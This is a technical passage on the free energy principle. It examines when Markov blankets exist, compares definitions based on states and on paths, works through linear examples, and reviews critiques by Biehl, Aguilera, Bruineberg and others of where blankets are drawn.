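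The slope of F is five times that of the surprisal at every point, so μ also moves downhill on F, and the belief assigned to μ approaches the posterior. The correspondence is this simple only because there is a single internal variable. With several, the two slopes can point in different directions.

In their 2022 paper, Friston and colleagues take a shorter route from surprisal to free energy. They define the belief encoded by the most likely internal state as the exact posterior. The divergence is then zero by definition, so free energy equals surprisal, and a flow that descends surprisal also descends free energy.

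They discuss a difficulty with this. In ordinary variational inference, the data are fixed, so the surprisal of the data is constant and any fall in free energy comes from the divergence. In their equation, the divergence is always zero, so any fall comes from the surprisal. They ask whether describing this flow as inference is "just teleological window-dressing".

Friston and colleagues answer with a second argument, which compares the system with a Bayesian filter. They replace the memoryless noise with smooth fluctuations, and describe the system by its position, velocity, acceleration and so on. The most likely course of the system then solves an equation with two terms. The first carries the present motion forward, which serves as a prediction, and the second moves the system toward lower surprisal, which serves as an update. The Kalman filter in the section on control theory also alternated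 between prediction and correction. Friston and colleagues conclude that the most likely internal and active paths are those of a Bayesian filter, and they regard this as more than an "as if" description. However, the argument requires the fluctuations to be smooth, and the description is exact only for linear flows. For other flows, it is accurate only over short times.

Free energy doesn't always fall. Noise can raise it, and strong circulation can temporarily raise even its average. In a system that only circulates, without noise, it rises and falls forever. Da Costa and colleagues simulated systems that started from a very improbable blanket state. Average free energy fell almost steadily in some runs. But the predictions of the external states became accurate only when the system was back at its steady state, after about 100 time steps, whereas inference would be most useful to an organism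 just after a surprise.

The derivation so far uses Gaussian densities. For other smooth densities, Da Costa and colleagues use the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around one of the peaks, so the map and the beliefs become approximate. The derivation also assumes that each blanket state has a single most likely internal state, or at least that adding velocities and higher derivatives to the description leaves only one.

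### Dividing the blanket into sensory and active states

The derivation so far has no place for action, because the single blanket variable b responds to both η and μ. To include action, we need to divide the blanket into a sensory state s, which the inside does not influence directly, and an active state a, which the outside does not influence directly. A simple case is a chain of four variables, each with independent noise of strength 1:

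dη/dt = −2η + s + noise

ds/dt = η − 2s + a + noise

da/dt = s − 2a + μ + noise

dμ/dt = a − 2μ + noise

The motion of the active states a does not depend on the external states η, so both a and the internal states μ move, on average, down the slope of −ln p(s, a, μ). If we again let free energy stand for this surprisal, both active and internal states reduce it. Active states also affect the sensory states, so in the theory they are interpreted as bringing about the sensations that the system expects.

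Da Costa and colleagues also interpret this as control. For each sensory state, the average active and internal states minimise the squared distance of s, a and μ from zero, weighted by a precision matrix, so zero acts as the set point of a regulator. For sensory signals that one can break down into integrals and derivatives, they obtain a form of the proportional, integral and derivative control that most engineered controllers use. But both the set point and the weights come from the steady-state density, so the "goal" is just the state the system is usually in. The integral controller in the section on control theory, by contrast, had a target that someone could specify in advance and that the controller could fail to reach.

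The chain also shows that whether a synchronisation map exists depends on what we treat as known. Given both s and a, the average of η is s/2 and the average of μ is a/2. The blanket states (s, a) = (2, 1) and (0, 1) both give an internal average of 0.5, but the external averages are 1 and 0. The condition of Da Costa and colleagues therefore fails, so there is no map.

In their 2022 paper, however, Friston and colleagues treat only the sensory state as known. Given s, the averages of η, a and μ are s/2, 2s/3 and s/3, so a map does exist, with the external average 1.5 times the internal one. They also limit the principle to "large particles with a nontrivial internal dynamics", which must have more internal states than sensory states, and more active states than sensory states. The chain has a map even though it is too small to meet this condition.

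### Influences, densities and paths

Versions of the principle define the blanket differently. Friston's 2013 paper defined it by the influences missing from the equations of motion, so that external and internal states could affect each other only through sensory and active states. The derivation above uses the later definition, independence in the steady-state density, as does the 2021 paper by Da Costa and colleagues.

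A system can meet one definition without meeting the other. In the circulating version of the three-variable example, η and μ influence each other directly, but the steady-state density is unchanged, so it still has a perfect blanket. Da Costa and colleagues make this point with a very similar example.

Arguing in the other direction, from missing influences to independence, requires a further assumption. The influence of one variable on another is a sum of several terms, and nonzero terms can cancel. Friston and colleagues define "sparse coupling" to mean that every term is zero, which excludes cases where terms cancel. They treat these cases as exceptions.

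*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) uses paths instead of the steady-state density. A path is the whole course of a variable over some interval of time. The paper's blanket condition is that internal and external paths are independent given the blanket's path. If we also know the starting states, this condition follows from the equations of motion, provided that the noise in each variable is independent of the noise in the others and no variable's motion depends on both η and μ. The probability of all the paths together then separates into one factor without μ and another without η.

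The four-variable chain meets this condition, since η affects only s and μ affects only a. The original three-variable example does not, even though its steady-state density has a perfect blanket. In that example b responds to both η and μ, so if b rises unusually fast, the cause could be a high η or a high μ. Learning that μ was low is then evidence that η was high. The inside and outside are therefore independent given b at a single moment, but dependent given its whole history.

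In the path version, the synchronisation map takes the most likely internal path, given the blanket path, to a belief about external paths. Ramstead and colleagues describe a corresponding result about motion, in which the most likely path of the internal and active states, given any sensory path, makes the total free energy along the path stationary. Small changes to the path would hardly alter this total.

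The path version also offers a way to close the gap between the average internal state and the actual one. Systems large enough for their random fluctuations to average out always follow the most likely path. Friston and colleagues call them conservative particles. Suppose the cell in the three-variable example had 100 copies of the enzyme, each responding to b in the same way but with its own noise. Given b, the variance of their mean activity would be 0.005 instead of 0.5. The average divergence between the belief assigned to this mean and the exact posterior would fall from 2 to 0.02. A large cell's internal state can therefore stay close, at every moment, to the state that encodes the exact posterior, while a single enzyme's activity matches that state only on average.

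The main versions compare as follows.

| Version | Blanket condition | Steady state | What encodes the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | No direct influence between η and μ | Assumed | Internal states |
| 2021 | η and μ independent given b in the steady-state density | Assumed | Average internal state given b |
| 2022, for states | The same independence, derived from sparse coupling | Assumed | Most likely internal state given s |
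| 2022, for paths | Paths of η and μ independent given the path of b | Not needed | Most likely internal path given the blanket path |

In his doctoral thesis, *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, Da Costa (2023) calls the path definition the proper one and says this became clear only after the 2021 paper. He hopes the earlier results will still hold under the path definition because of what he calls the sparse coupling conjecture. The conjecture is that a blanket over paths implies a blanket over states in systems that are sufficiently nonlinear and have enough variables. He reports partial demonstrations of it and says it always holds for the smooth fluctuations described above.

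Papers from 2026 still define the Markov blanket differently. De Vries relies on the steady-state density and takes his derivation largely from Friston's 2019 monograph. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) defines the blanket through paths but still requires a nonequilibrium steady state. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* distinguishes Pearl's statistical blanket, which one can identify from a joint distribution, from Friston's dynamical one, which also restricts the flow of influence.

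In their 2021 paper, Da Costa and colleagues use the steady-state density as the generative model, the account of how external causes produce sensations. The belief encoded by the average internal state is then correct by construction. De Vries instead treats the generative model as a separate density that belongs to the agent. He says that internal states can be mapped to beliefs in more than one way, each corresponding to a different method of inference. For an artificial agent, he regards the choice of map as the designer's decision. A cell has no designer, and the assumptions of noisy motion, a steady state and a blanket do not determine which map to use.

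## For which systems does that derivation hold?

The derivation holds only for systems whose internal and external states are independent given the blanket. The absence of direct influences between these states does not guarantee this independence, as a chain of three variables shows.

### A chain without a blanket

Suppose that η influences b and b influences μ, with no influence in the other direction:

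dη/dt = −η + noise

db/dt = η − b + noise

dμ/dt = b − μ + noise

The noise in each line is independent and has strength 1. The steady-state variances and covariances are as follows.

| | η | b | μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| η | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| b | 1/2 | 3/2 | 7/8 |
| μ | 1/4 | 7/8 | 15/8 |

The covariance of η and μ given b is therefore

1/4 − (1/2)(7/8)/(3/2) = −1/24

This corresponds to a partial correlation of about −0.04. Someone who already knows b can still learn a little about η from μ, so b is not a Markov blanket, even though η can affect μ only through b.

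The reason is that μ depends on past values of b, which the present value does not determine. Apart from its own noise, μ is a running sum of past values of b, with weight e^(−τ) on the value from a time τ ago. Suppose we know the present b and learn that η is high. A high η pushes b upwards, so b was probably lower a little earlier, and μ is probably lower as a result. Given the present b, the covariance between η and the value of b a time τ ago is −τe^(−τ)/6. Integrating this over τ with weight e^(−τ) gives −1/24 again.

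If we knew the whole course of b, we could learn nothing more about η from μ, because μ would then depend only on things we already knew and on its own noise.

The effect grows quickly with the strength of the influences. If both are half as strong, the partial correlation is −0.003, and if both are twice as strong, it is −0.21. The cell in the previous section did not have this problem because its influences were reciprocal, with η influencing b exactly as strongly as b influenced η. When the noise is also equal, the precision matrix has the same pattern as the influences, so a missing influence appears as a zero.

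In the one-way chain, the internal state contains information about the outside that the present blanket lacks, as a memory can. A squirrel may have no sensory trace of a nut it buried last week, but its brain still holds information about where the nut is. Inside and outside are therefore dependent even given the squirrel's current blanket states. An exact blanket in the steady-state density excludes this dependence, so it rules out memory of anything the blanket does not currently register.

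### The original lemma and its counterexamples

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai proved in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* that the two published definitions of the blanket are not equivalent. One requires certain influences between variables to be missing, and the other requires η and μ to be independent given s and a in the steady-state density. In one of their examples, the four variables influence each other only in the permitted ways, but η and μ have a partial correlation of about 0.15 given s and a, so the system meets only the first definition.

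They then granted both conditions and examined the next step of the argument, which expresses the average motion of the active and internal states in terms of the slope of −ln p(s, a, μ). The 2013 paper uses only the slope with respect to the variable that is moving. But circulation can link that variable to others, which adds terms to the equation. The 2013 paper left these terms out without stating the assumption needed to do so.

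One could assume that no circulation links the different groups. Any influence between two groups must then run both ways. Since μ does not influence s, s cannot influence μ either, and the groups form a chain from η through s and a to μ. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai question whether s should still be called "sensory" if it can influence the internal states only through the active states.

Their most direct criticism concerns the free energy lemma of 2013. Taken at face value, it says that one can label each internal state with a belief about η in such a way that active and internal states descend free energy. One of their counterexamples has a single influence, from a to η:

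dη/dt = −η + 0.5a + noise

The variables s, a and μ each decay at rate 1, with independent noise of strength 1. The system satisfies both blanket conditions. Given the other variables, η has a mean of a/4 and a variance of 17/16. The average motion of a is −a, which is exactly a descent on the surprisal of (s, a, μ). For a to descend free energy at the same rate, the divergence between the belief and the posterior would have to be the same for every value of a. It cannot be, because the posterior changes with a, while the belief depends only on μ. If the belief has a mean of 0, for example, the average motion of a would have to be −18a/17, rather than −a, to descend free energy.

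This system is artificial because its internal state does not interact with anything. But the proof shows that, for equations of the 2013 form, the lemma holds only if the active state a contains no information about the external state η beyond what s and μ already provide. The lemma therefore excludes agents whose actions have effects that their senses do not yet register.

The belief can be badly wrong even when the lemma holds. In a second example, a chain with reciprocal influences, η has a mean of s/2 and a variance of 1 given the blanket. Suppose we assign every internal state the same belief, that η has a mean of 10 and a variance of 1. The divergence from the posterior is then (10 − s/2)²/2, which does not depend on a or μ. So active and internal states descend this free energy exactly as they descend surprisal, although the belief never changes and the divergence is 50 when s is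 0. A system can therefore descend free energy even when the belief we assign to it does not respond to evidence.

In *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021) accepted that neither blanket condition implies the other. They replied that the principle applies only to blankets that arise when influences are sparse, and conceded that early versions did not make this explicit. They also argued that the counterexamples to the lemma do not apply to the current theory, which links beliefs to the average internal state.

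Biehl, Pollock and Kanai had already agreed that the newer version escapes these counterexamples, but they regard it as a different proposal. The average internal state given the blanket states b depends only on b, so they find it unclear why we should say that the internal states encode the belief when the blanket states would do so at least as well.

Friston and colleagues answer that even when beliefs are badly wrong, the size of the divergence does not matter as long as it is roughly constant, because adding a constant to free energy leaves its slope unchanged. This is correct about motion, but the constant measures the error in the belief, so we cannot tell from the motion whether the belief is accurate. Accordingly, they conclude only that a system at steady state can always be read as "approximating approximate Bayesian inference".

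They illustrate the conditions with a mercury thermometer. The surrounding temperature is external, the temperature of the mercury is sensory, its volume is active, and the height of the column is internal. They point out that once we know the volume, we learn nothing more about the height from the surrounding temperature. This is true if the height follows the volume instantly. If the column lagged behind, the thermometer would resemble the one-way chain above, and we would learn a little more from the surrounding temperature.

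### How common are exact blankets?

If the principle applies only where sparse influences produce a blanket, its generality depends on how often they do. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021), Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues studied this in linear systems with weak influences and equal noise, where one can calculate the answer.

They found that the largest violations come from blanket states that influence both sides. Suppose b follows its own random course and drives both η and μ, each with unit strength. Knowing b now does not tell us its earlier values, which also affected both η and μ, so η and μ have a partial correlation of 0.2, five times as large as in the one-way chain.

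In the full loop that the principle assumes, sensory and active states may both influence the two sides. With one variable in each group, and weak influences, the partial correlation between η and μ is approximately

(c_ηs c_μs + c_ηa c_μa)/4

where c_ηs is the strength of the influence of s on η, and so on. If all four influences have a strength of 0.2, this is only 0.02, so a weakly coupled system may have a good approximate blanket. For an exact blanket, however, these terms must vanish or cancel, and so must all the smaller terms that the approximation leaves out.

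Aguilera and colleagues identify two exceptions. In a circular loop, where η influences s, s influences μ, μ influences a, and a influences η, the terms above vanish, but smaller ones generally remain. In a loop whose influences are all perfectly symmetrical, the blanket is exact. Such a system can be out of equilibrium only because of what happens within each group, not because of how the organism and its environment interact. Aguilera and colleagues consider this symmetry unrealistic for organisms, which exchange matter and energy with their surroundings very asymmetrically.

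They also found that a synchronisation map is much easier to obtain than a blanket. For example, the one-way chain has a map even though b is not a blanket. Given b, the average external state is b/3 and the average internal state is 7b/12, so the map from internal to external is multiplication by 4/7. The existence of a map therefore cannot be evidence of a blanket.

### The average motion and the motion of the average

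Aguilera and colleagues object to the derivation's step from averages to behaviour, even for systems with an exact blanket. The free energy slope describes the average motion of the internal states that occur with a given blanket state b. This differs from the motion of the average internal state, which changes as b changes.

The three-variable cell from the previous section illustrates the difference. Given b, the average internal state is b/4, and the average motion of μ is 0.5b − 2(b/4), which is zero for every b. But the average internal state still moves, because b does. When b is 2, the average motion of b is −2.75, so b/4 changes at an average rate of about −0.69, plus noise. The average internal state is always at the minimum of free energy for the current b, and that minimum moves as b changes. The slope of free energy is zero there, so we can't use it to predict where the average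 internal state goes next.

Aguilera and colleagues show that, when influences are weak, the two motions agree only if there is no noise and the blanket has no influence on the outside. They also simulated small systems with two external, one sensory, one active and two internal variables. The course they calculated from the average motion soon drifted from the true average, even when the noise was very small, because errors accumulated.

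A defender can retreat to the claim that systems descend free energy only on average, as Friston and colleagues did in their reply to Biehl, Pollock and Kanai. Aguilera and colleagues answer that even this average can mislead, and they give an example with two variables. A similar one is

dy/dt = −y + 2b + noise

db/dt = −0.5y − b + noise

Without the noise, this system spirals towards zero. But when b is 1, y averages 0.46 and its average motion is +1.54, away from zero. This average motion is correct for that instant, but it leaves out how b will change and pull y back.

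Despite this objection, the free energy slope correctly describes how μ settles around the value that encodes the posterior if b stays fixed for long enough. The slope is therefore a good description of systems whose internal states react much faster than their blanket changes, but not of systems whose internal states react slowly.

*Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima* (Ramstead and Sakthivadivel, 2022), a comment on the critique, discusses the ambiguity in how earlier papers described the motion of the most likely state. It also argues that Aguilera and colleagues misinterpreted the slopes and minima of surprisal and free energy, but it credits the debate with much of the recent progress in understanding the principle's scope.

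### Sparse influences in large systems

Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, agree that missing influences do not guarantee a blanket. They show that when the steady-state density is Gaussian, a blanket also requires a restriction on circulation. In the one-way chain, η and μ do not influence each other, but the circulation matrix Q still links them with a strength of 1/4.

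Their main condition is that no circulation links the external and sensory states with the active and internal states. Circulation between η and s, or between a and μ, is allowed. In a linear system that satisfies this condition, the missing influences do produce an exact blanket. The following equations are an example:

dη/dt = −3η + 3s − a + noise

ds/dt = −η − s + a + noise

da/dt = s − 3a + 3μ + noise

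dμ/dt = s − a − μ + noise

This system has the same steady-state density as the four-variable chain in the previous section, but s influences μ directly and a influences η directly. So a system can have an exact blanket without being a simple chain or having symmetrical influences.

However, only exact combinations of coefficients meet the condition on circulation. With one variable in each group and equal noise of fixed strength, the permitted influences have 12 coefficients, counting each variable's effect on itself. A system that meets the condition has only nine free parameters, seven in the precision matrix and two in Q. Its 12 coefficients must therefore satisfy three exact equations, and coefficients drawn at random from a continuous distribution would do so with probability zero.

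Heins and Da Costa reply that whether such systems are rare depends on which systems we expect to find in nature. Their work builds on *Stochastic chaos and Markov blankets*, a 2021 paper by Friston, Heins and others, which looked for blankets in nonlinear systems, where the circulation can vary from state to state. Heins and Da Costa show that, apart from special cases, missing influences still coincide with independence if the circulation between two variables varies only with those two. They suggest this may hold where interactions are short-range, as between neighbouring particles or animals in a group.

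Their other argument is based on the size of the system. If both circulation and statistical dependence are local, each variable has links with only a few others. The terms that could break the blanket are products of these links, and the links seldom overlap in a large system. For example, if two lists of 100 numbers each have five nonzero entries in random places, the probability that they share no nonzero place is 0.77. For lists of 10,000 numbers, still with five nonzero entries each, the probability is 0.998.

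This makes approximate blankets plausible in large systems, but it assumes much of what it is meant to show, because local statistical dependence means that most pairs of variables are already independent given the rest. The one-way chain also shows that local influences do not guarantee local circulation.

Ramstead and colleagues report a stronger result by Sakthivadivel, who proved a weakened version of the sparse coupling conjecture. For a broad class of systems with quadratic surprisal, the probability of finding an approximate Markov blanket tends to one as the number of variables grows. They conclude that essentially all physical systems have Markov blankets.

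How good an approximate blanket is depends on how we measure the approximation, and counting independent pairs of variables can miss information that the internal variables hold together. Suppose a system consists of 1,000 separate copies of the one-way chain, with all the η variables outside and all the μ variables inside. Of the million external-internal pairs, 99.9% are exactly independent given the blanket, and the others have a partial correlation of only −0.04. But together the internal variables contain about 0.76 nats of information about the outside that the blanket does not, slightly more than the result of a fair coin toss (0.69 nats).

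### Organisms without a steady state

The derivation also assumes a steady-state density. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (the Beer who evolved the circle-catching agent) object that organisms do not have one, because organisms grow, learn and eventually die. The philosophers Colombo and Palacios make the same objection. Aguilera and colleagues cite Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer to support a related point, that a living thing's behaviour depends on its particular history, which an average over many histories leaves out.

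A steady-state density for the whole life of a mortal system can only describe it as dead. Suppose a cell has a 1% chance of dying in each hour. The probability that it is still alive is 0.37 after 100 hours and 0.00004 after 1,000 hours. The distribution stops changing only when the cell is certainly dead.

One possible answer is to apply the principle only over short periods. A cell's receptors may settle within seconds while the cell takes an hour to grow, so over a few minutes the distribution of its states may be almost steady. Millidge and colleagues call the steady state "clearly a special case" and compare it to a phenotype, a recognisable pattern that stays much the same for some time. Used this way, the principle can describe how a cell responds to sugar, but not how the cell develops or what it learns over its life.

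The path-based version of the principle does not need a steady state. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, grants that the derivations of Aguilera and colleagues are largely correct and that the state-based version is unsuitable for certain simple systems. He conjectures that a path-based version would restore the principle's explanatory power in a wide range of physical settings.

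The path-based formulation covers the one-way chain, where η and μ are independent given the whole course of b. It can also describe a system that grows or runs down, since a path need not return to where it started. But its blanket condition excludes some systems that meet the steady-state condition, such as the three-variable cell. The groups of variables must also stay the same throughout the path, which is hard to reconcile with a cell that absorbs molecules and divides.

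The path version also changes what encodes the belief. In the one-way chain, the best estimate of η from the present and past values of b is

0.41b − 0.17 × (sum of past values of b, with weights e^(−1.41τ))

The average μ is also a weighted sum of past values of b, but with weights e^(−τ). Two histories of b can therefore end with the same b and the same average μ but require different estimates of η. One could recover the right estimate from the whole course of the average μ, because that determines the whole course of b, but not from the average μ at one moment. The history matters little in this example, since knowing it reduces the variance of η only from 0.833 to 0.828. Still, the path version no longer includes the original idea that a system's internal state at a given time encodes what it believes at that time.

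The table below brings the assumptions together. Different versions of the principle need different ones.

| Assumption | Systems that meet it | Systems that do not |
|---|---|---|
| A steady-state density | Linear systems whose variables drift back to their usual levels; a cell over a few minutes, approximately | A growing or mortal organism over its whole life |
| η and μ independent given b at one moment | The three-variable cell; symmetrical loops; many weakly coupled systems, approximately | The one-way chain; a blanket state that drives both sides; an animal that remembers what it no longer senses |
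| No circulation between (η, s) and (a, μ) | The four-variable chain; the example based on Heins and Da Costa's condition | Almost all linear loops with randomly chosen influences |
| A synchronisation map | The three-variable cell; the one-way chain, even without a blanket | A cell whose enzyme does not respond to its receptors; the four-variable chain, given both s and a |
| The average internal state moves as the average motion indicates | Weakly coupled systems without noise that only observe, approximately | The three-variable cell |
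| η and μ independent given the whole path of b | The one-way chain; the four-variable chain | The three-variable cell |

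## How does the answer depend on where the Markov blanket is drawn?

A system that meets every assumption of the derivation can still have more than one Markov blanket. The same variable may be internal under one choice of blanket, external under another and part of the blanket under a third, so the beliefs we assign to the system depend on which blanket we choose.

### Five variables in a chain

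Take five variables, x₁ to x₅, each coupled only to its neighbours:

dxᵢ/dt = −2xᵢ + xᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ₊₁ + noise

The noise is independent and has strength 1, and the two end variables have one neighbour each. As with the three-variable cell, the precision matrix has the same pattern as the couplings, with 2 on the diagonal, −1 between neighbours and 0 everywhere else. Given x₃, the variables on one side of it are independent of those on the other. The same is true of x₂ and x₄, so any one of these three is a valid blanket by itself.

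Suppose we count x₁ as internal. If the blanket is x₂, then x₃ is external. If the blanket is x₄, then x₃ is internal.

When one variable is known, the averages of the others fall evenly along the chain on each side of it. If x₂ is 2, for example, x₁ averages 1, and x₃, x₄ and x₅ average 1.5, 1 and 0.5. A synchronisation map exists for all three blankets, so in each case we can ask what belief about x₅ corresponds to an average of 1 for x₁.

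| Blanket | Internal | External | Blanket value at which x₁ averages 1 | Mean of the belief about x₅ | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ | x₁ | x₃, x₄, x₅ | 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| x₃ | x₁, x₂ | x₄, x₅ | 3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| x₄ | x₁, x₂, x₃ | x₅ | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |

All three beliefs are correct, because each is the exact posterior given a different variable. But we cannot say what an average of 1 for x₁ means until we choose a blanket. Under the third choice, the system has no beliefs about x₃, because x₃ is internal.

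The density does not determine which side is the inside, either. We could just as well call x₅ internal and read it as inferring x₁. If we allow larger blankets, there are 18 ways to divide the chain into two sides and a blanket, before we choose which side is the inside. A chain of ten variables has 3,036 such divisions.

In some of these divisions, the internal states cannot encode beliefs about the external states. For example, x₂ and x₄ separate x₃ from both ends of the chain, much as a membrane surrounds a cell. But if x₂ rises by 1 and x₄ falls by 1, the average of x₃ stays the same while the averages of x₁ and x₅ both change, so no synchronisation map can take the average of x₃ to the averages of x₁ and x₅.

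The path version of the principle leaves a similar choice. It rules out the single-variable blankets, because each of them responds to both sides, but it allows a blanket made of x₂ and x₃, or one made of x₃ and x₄, which makes x₂ internal.

### Changing the coordinates

Whether a blanket exists also depends on how we measure the system. Suppose an electrode meant to record x₃ also picks up x₅, so we observe y = x₃ + x₅ in place of x₃. We have lost no information, since we can recover x₃ by subtracting x₅ from y. But y is not a blanket between the two sides of the chain. For a fixed y, a higher x₅ implies a lower x₃, and therefore probably a lower x₂. The partial correlation between x₂ and x₅ is −0.41 given y, whereas it was zero given x₃.

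Mixing internal variables with each other, or external variables with each other, generally preserves a Markov blanket, but mixing variables from different groups can destroy a blanket or create a trivial one. For example, any Gaussian system can be described using combinations of its variables that vary independently. Every possible grouping of these new variables has a blanket, but no variable carries information about any other, so every belief is constant.

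A defender could answer that physics favours some coordinates over others, because forces act between neighbouring places. This is a good answer for a cell membrane, but it is less convincing for quantities that a researcher constructs by averaging, such as the activity of a brain region.

### Neurons, brains, bodies and canes

The chain can stand for a person exploring the ground with a cane. Let x₁ be activity in the brain, x₂ the signals in the nerves of the arm, x₃ the hand, x₄ the cane and x₅ the ground. Real influences are far more complicated than this chain. A blanket at the nerves encloses the brain, one at the hand encloses the body up to the hand, and one at the cane encloses the body and the cane. We could also draw a much smaller blanket around a single neuron.

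Philosophers disagree about what this means for the mind. Jakob Hohwy defines internalism as the view that all perceptual and cognitive processing happens within the Markov blanket, and he sees a tension between the free energy principle and the idea that minds extend into bodies and tools. Clark, in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, replies that a biological agent's blanket is neither unique nor fixed. He thinks this favours the extended view, since the blanket may be at the hand at one time and at the tip of the cane at another.

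Many proponents of the principle accept that blankets are nested. In 2018 Ramstead, Badcock and Friston suggested that a Markov blanket could be the surface of a cell, the states of our sensory tissues, or chosen nodes of the World Wide Web surrounding a province. In 2019 Ramstead and others described the human blanket as nested within larger ones that extend into the universe.

The best-known objection comes from *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2021), which points out that the 2019 paper presents blankets as a result of a system's own dynamics in one passage but describes "placing" a blanket around *Homo sapiens* in another. If researchers can place blankets wherever they like, blankets are useful for studying a system but cannot establish where it ends. Nesting is harmless by itself, since a liver and a liver cell can both be things. But it is a problem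 for anyone who wants to use blankets to decide whether the cane is part of the person's mind, because one blanket includes the cane and another excludes it.

### Pearl blankets and Friston blankets

Bruineberg and colleagues trace the problem to two uses of the term "Markov blanket". In Pearl's work, a blanket belongs to a graph that a modeller draws, with variables as nodes and arrows for dependence. A node's blanket consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents.

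Bruineberg and colleagues illustrate this with a motion-sensitive burglar alarm. A burglar or a cat may cause movement, and either movement or a power surge may set off the alarm. The blanket of "movement" therefore contains the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the surge. The surge is included because, once the alarm has gone off, learning that there was a surge makes movement less likely. These four clearly do not form a physical boundary around the movement. Bruineberg and colleagues call this kind of blanket a Pearl blanket.

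A Friston blanket is supposed to be a real boundary between an agent and its environment. Bruineberg and colleagues show how easily writers move from using a Markov blanket to model a boundary to treating the blanket as the boundary itself. In a 2018 paper, Allen and Friston first write that a boundary "can be described as a Markov blanket", which is a claim about a model. A page later, they write that a system's existence depends on conserving its boundary, "known technically as a Markov blanket".

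The mathematics does not justify this step, because the graph already reflects the modeller's choices. Researchers usually prefer the simplest graph that accounts for their data, so the result depends on what they measured. A brain scanner that averages over many thousands of neurons cannot reveal the blanket of a single one. The graph also doesn't label any node as internal, so the modeller has to choose one first, and a different choice gives a different blanket.

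Their main example is the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor's hammer and a command from the patient's cortex can both activate neurons in the spinal cord, which move the leg. Someone could also move the leg by kicking it. If we treat the cortical command as internal, its blanket contains the patient's intention, the spinal neurons and, as a co-parent, the hammer. Under Friston's 2013 rule, a blanket state that depends on external states is sensory, so the doctor's hammer counts as one of the patient's sensory states.

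Treating the spinal neurons as internal does not help. The blanket then includes the hammer and the patient's own cortical command, as parents of the internal state, and the stranger's kick, as a co-parent of the movement. The doctor's intention is external, so we would have to say that the spinal neurons infer it from the hammer. If we add the tendon to the graph between the hammer and the neurons, the tendon replaces the hammer in the blanket, although nothing about the patient has changed.

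Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that proponents must either keep Pearl's concept, which is sound but does not determine where agents end, or claim that blankets are real boundaries. That claim requires further premises, for instance that there is an agent at the centre and that the variables in the model correspond to real divisions in the world. The philosophical conclusions would then depend mostly on those premises. Keeping Pearl's concept leads to what they call "inference with a model", in which a scientist (or an animal) uses a model to learn about something else. Treating blankets as real boundaries leads to "inference within a model", in which one part of the model infers another.

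The journal published 35 commentaries. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) argues that the criticism should go further, because Friston blankets do not do what is claimed for them even if we accept them as a theoretical construct. *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption* (Aguilera and Buckley, 2022) traces the intuition behind blankets to networks without loops or time. Organisms and their surroundings influence each other in loops over time, and the one-way chain in the previous section shows that time alone can break a blanket.

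One can also defend Friston blankets by denying that a general theory of agents should provide a single boundary. On this view, applying a theory normally requires extra assumptions, and needing them is no reason to treat the boundary as a fiction. This seems right about science in general, but anyone who defends the blankets this way concedes that the extra assumptions, rather than the blanket condition, determine which boundary we get.

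In their response, *The Emperor Is Naked*, Bruineberg and colleagues group the commentaries around three questions: whether Friston blankets are just Pearl blankets, what using Friston blankets commits us to believing about the world, and what they can explain. The response ends by criticising the indiscriminate use of Markov blankets and the free energy principle.

Vicente Raja and colleagues had made a related complaint in 2021 about what they called the "Markov blanket trick". They argued that the free energy principle extends Bayesian inference to every domain simply by applying the blanket formalism to each one. Proponents can accept this description without treating it as a criticism, since many of them want a principle that covers stones as well as brains. The chain also shows that the trick does not always work, because x₂ and x₄ form a valid blanket that gives x₃ no beliefs.

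### A boundary that moves

When an animal walks across a room, its boundary moves with it. In *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, Abram Demski argues that Markov blankets cannot accommodate this movement, an argument he credits to Sam Eisenstat. He was mainly criticizing Critch's proposal, in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, to define an organism's boundary as an "approximate directed (dynamic) Markov blanket".

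Suppose each node of a graph describes what is at one place at one time. An animal starts in the middle of a room and goes left or right, depending on where it smells food. A blanket is a fixed set of nodes, chosen without knowing which way the animal will go. If the set encloses only the left-hand path, it misses the animal when the animal goes right. If it encloses both paths, it always includes some empty space. A fixed blanket therefore works only for an agent that stays still or moves predictably, but almost anything we would call an agent responds to what it senses.

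We could instead draw a graph with one node for the animal at each moment, wherever it is, but we would then have to identify the animal before looking for its blanket.

A reader replied that a blanket need not be a set of nodes in the original graph and can be any random variable, including one that we calculate from many nodes, such as the temperature of the animal's skin. This temperature is well defined even if we don't know where the skin is. Demski accepted that the argument had wrongly assumed a neat relation between blankets and a causal graph, and marked the post as no longer endorsed.

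The reply allows for moving blankets, but it can make it harder to tell which blanket states are inputs and which are outputs. We identify them from the arrows in a causal graph, which show what affects what. As Demski points out in the discussion, a variable calculated from shifting parts of the graph may have no simple place among those arrows. We also still need a rule for finding the skin.

### Rules for choosing

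The simplest rule is to take the smallest blanket, but it applies only once we have chosen the inside. Pearl calls a blanket with no superfluous members a Markov boundary. In the chain, the smallest blanket for x₁ is x₂. If we look for the smallest blanket in the whole chain, x₂, x₃ and x₄ are tied.

Another rule is to choose the blanket that changes most slowly, on the grounds that things have lasting boundaries. We can measure how long a variable keeps its value by the area under its autocorrelation curve, which is 3.2 for x₃ and 2.8 for x₂ and x₄. The rule therefore narrowly selects x₃, but it still does not determine which side is the inside.

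Friston's 2013 simulation of a primordial soup used a third rule. He took the eight most densely coupled subsystems as internal, and their parents, children and co-parents as the blanket. Bruineberg and colleagues object that he counted only electrochemical influences and ignored the Newtonian forces between the same particles, without explaining why. They also give little weight to the blanket's resemblance to a membrane, since particles that interact only at short range will have their blankets nearby.

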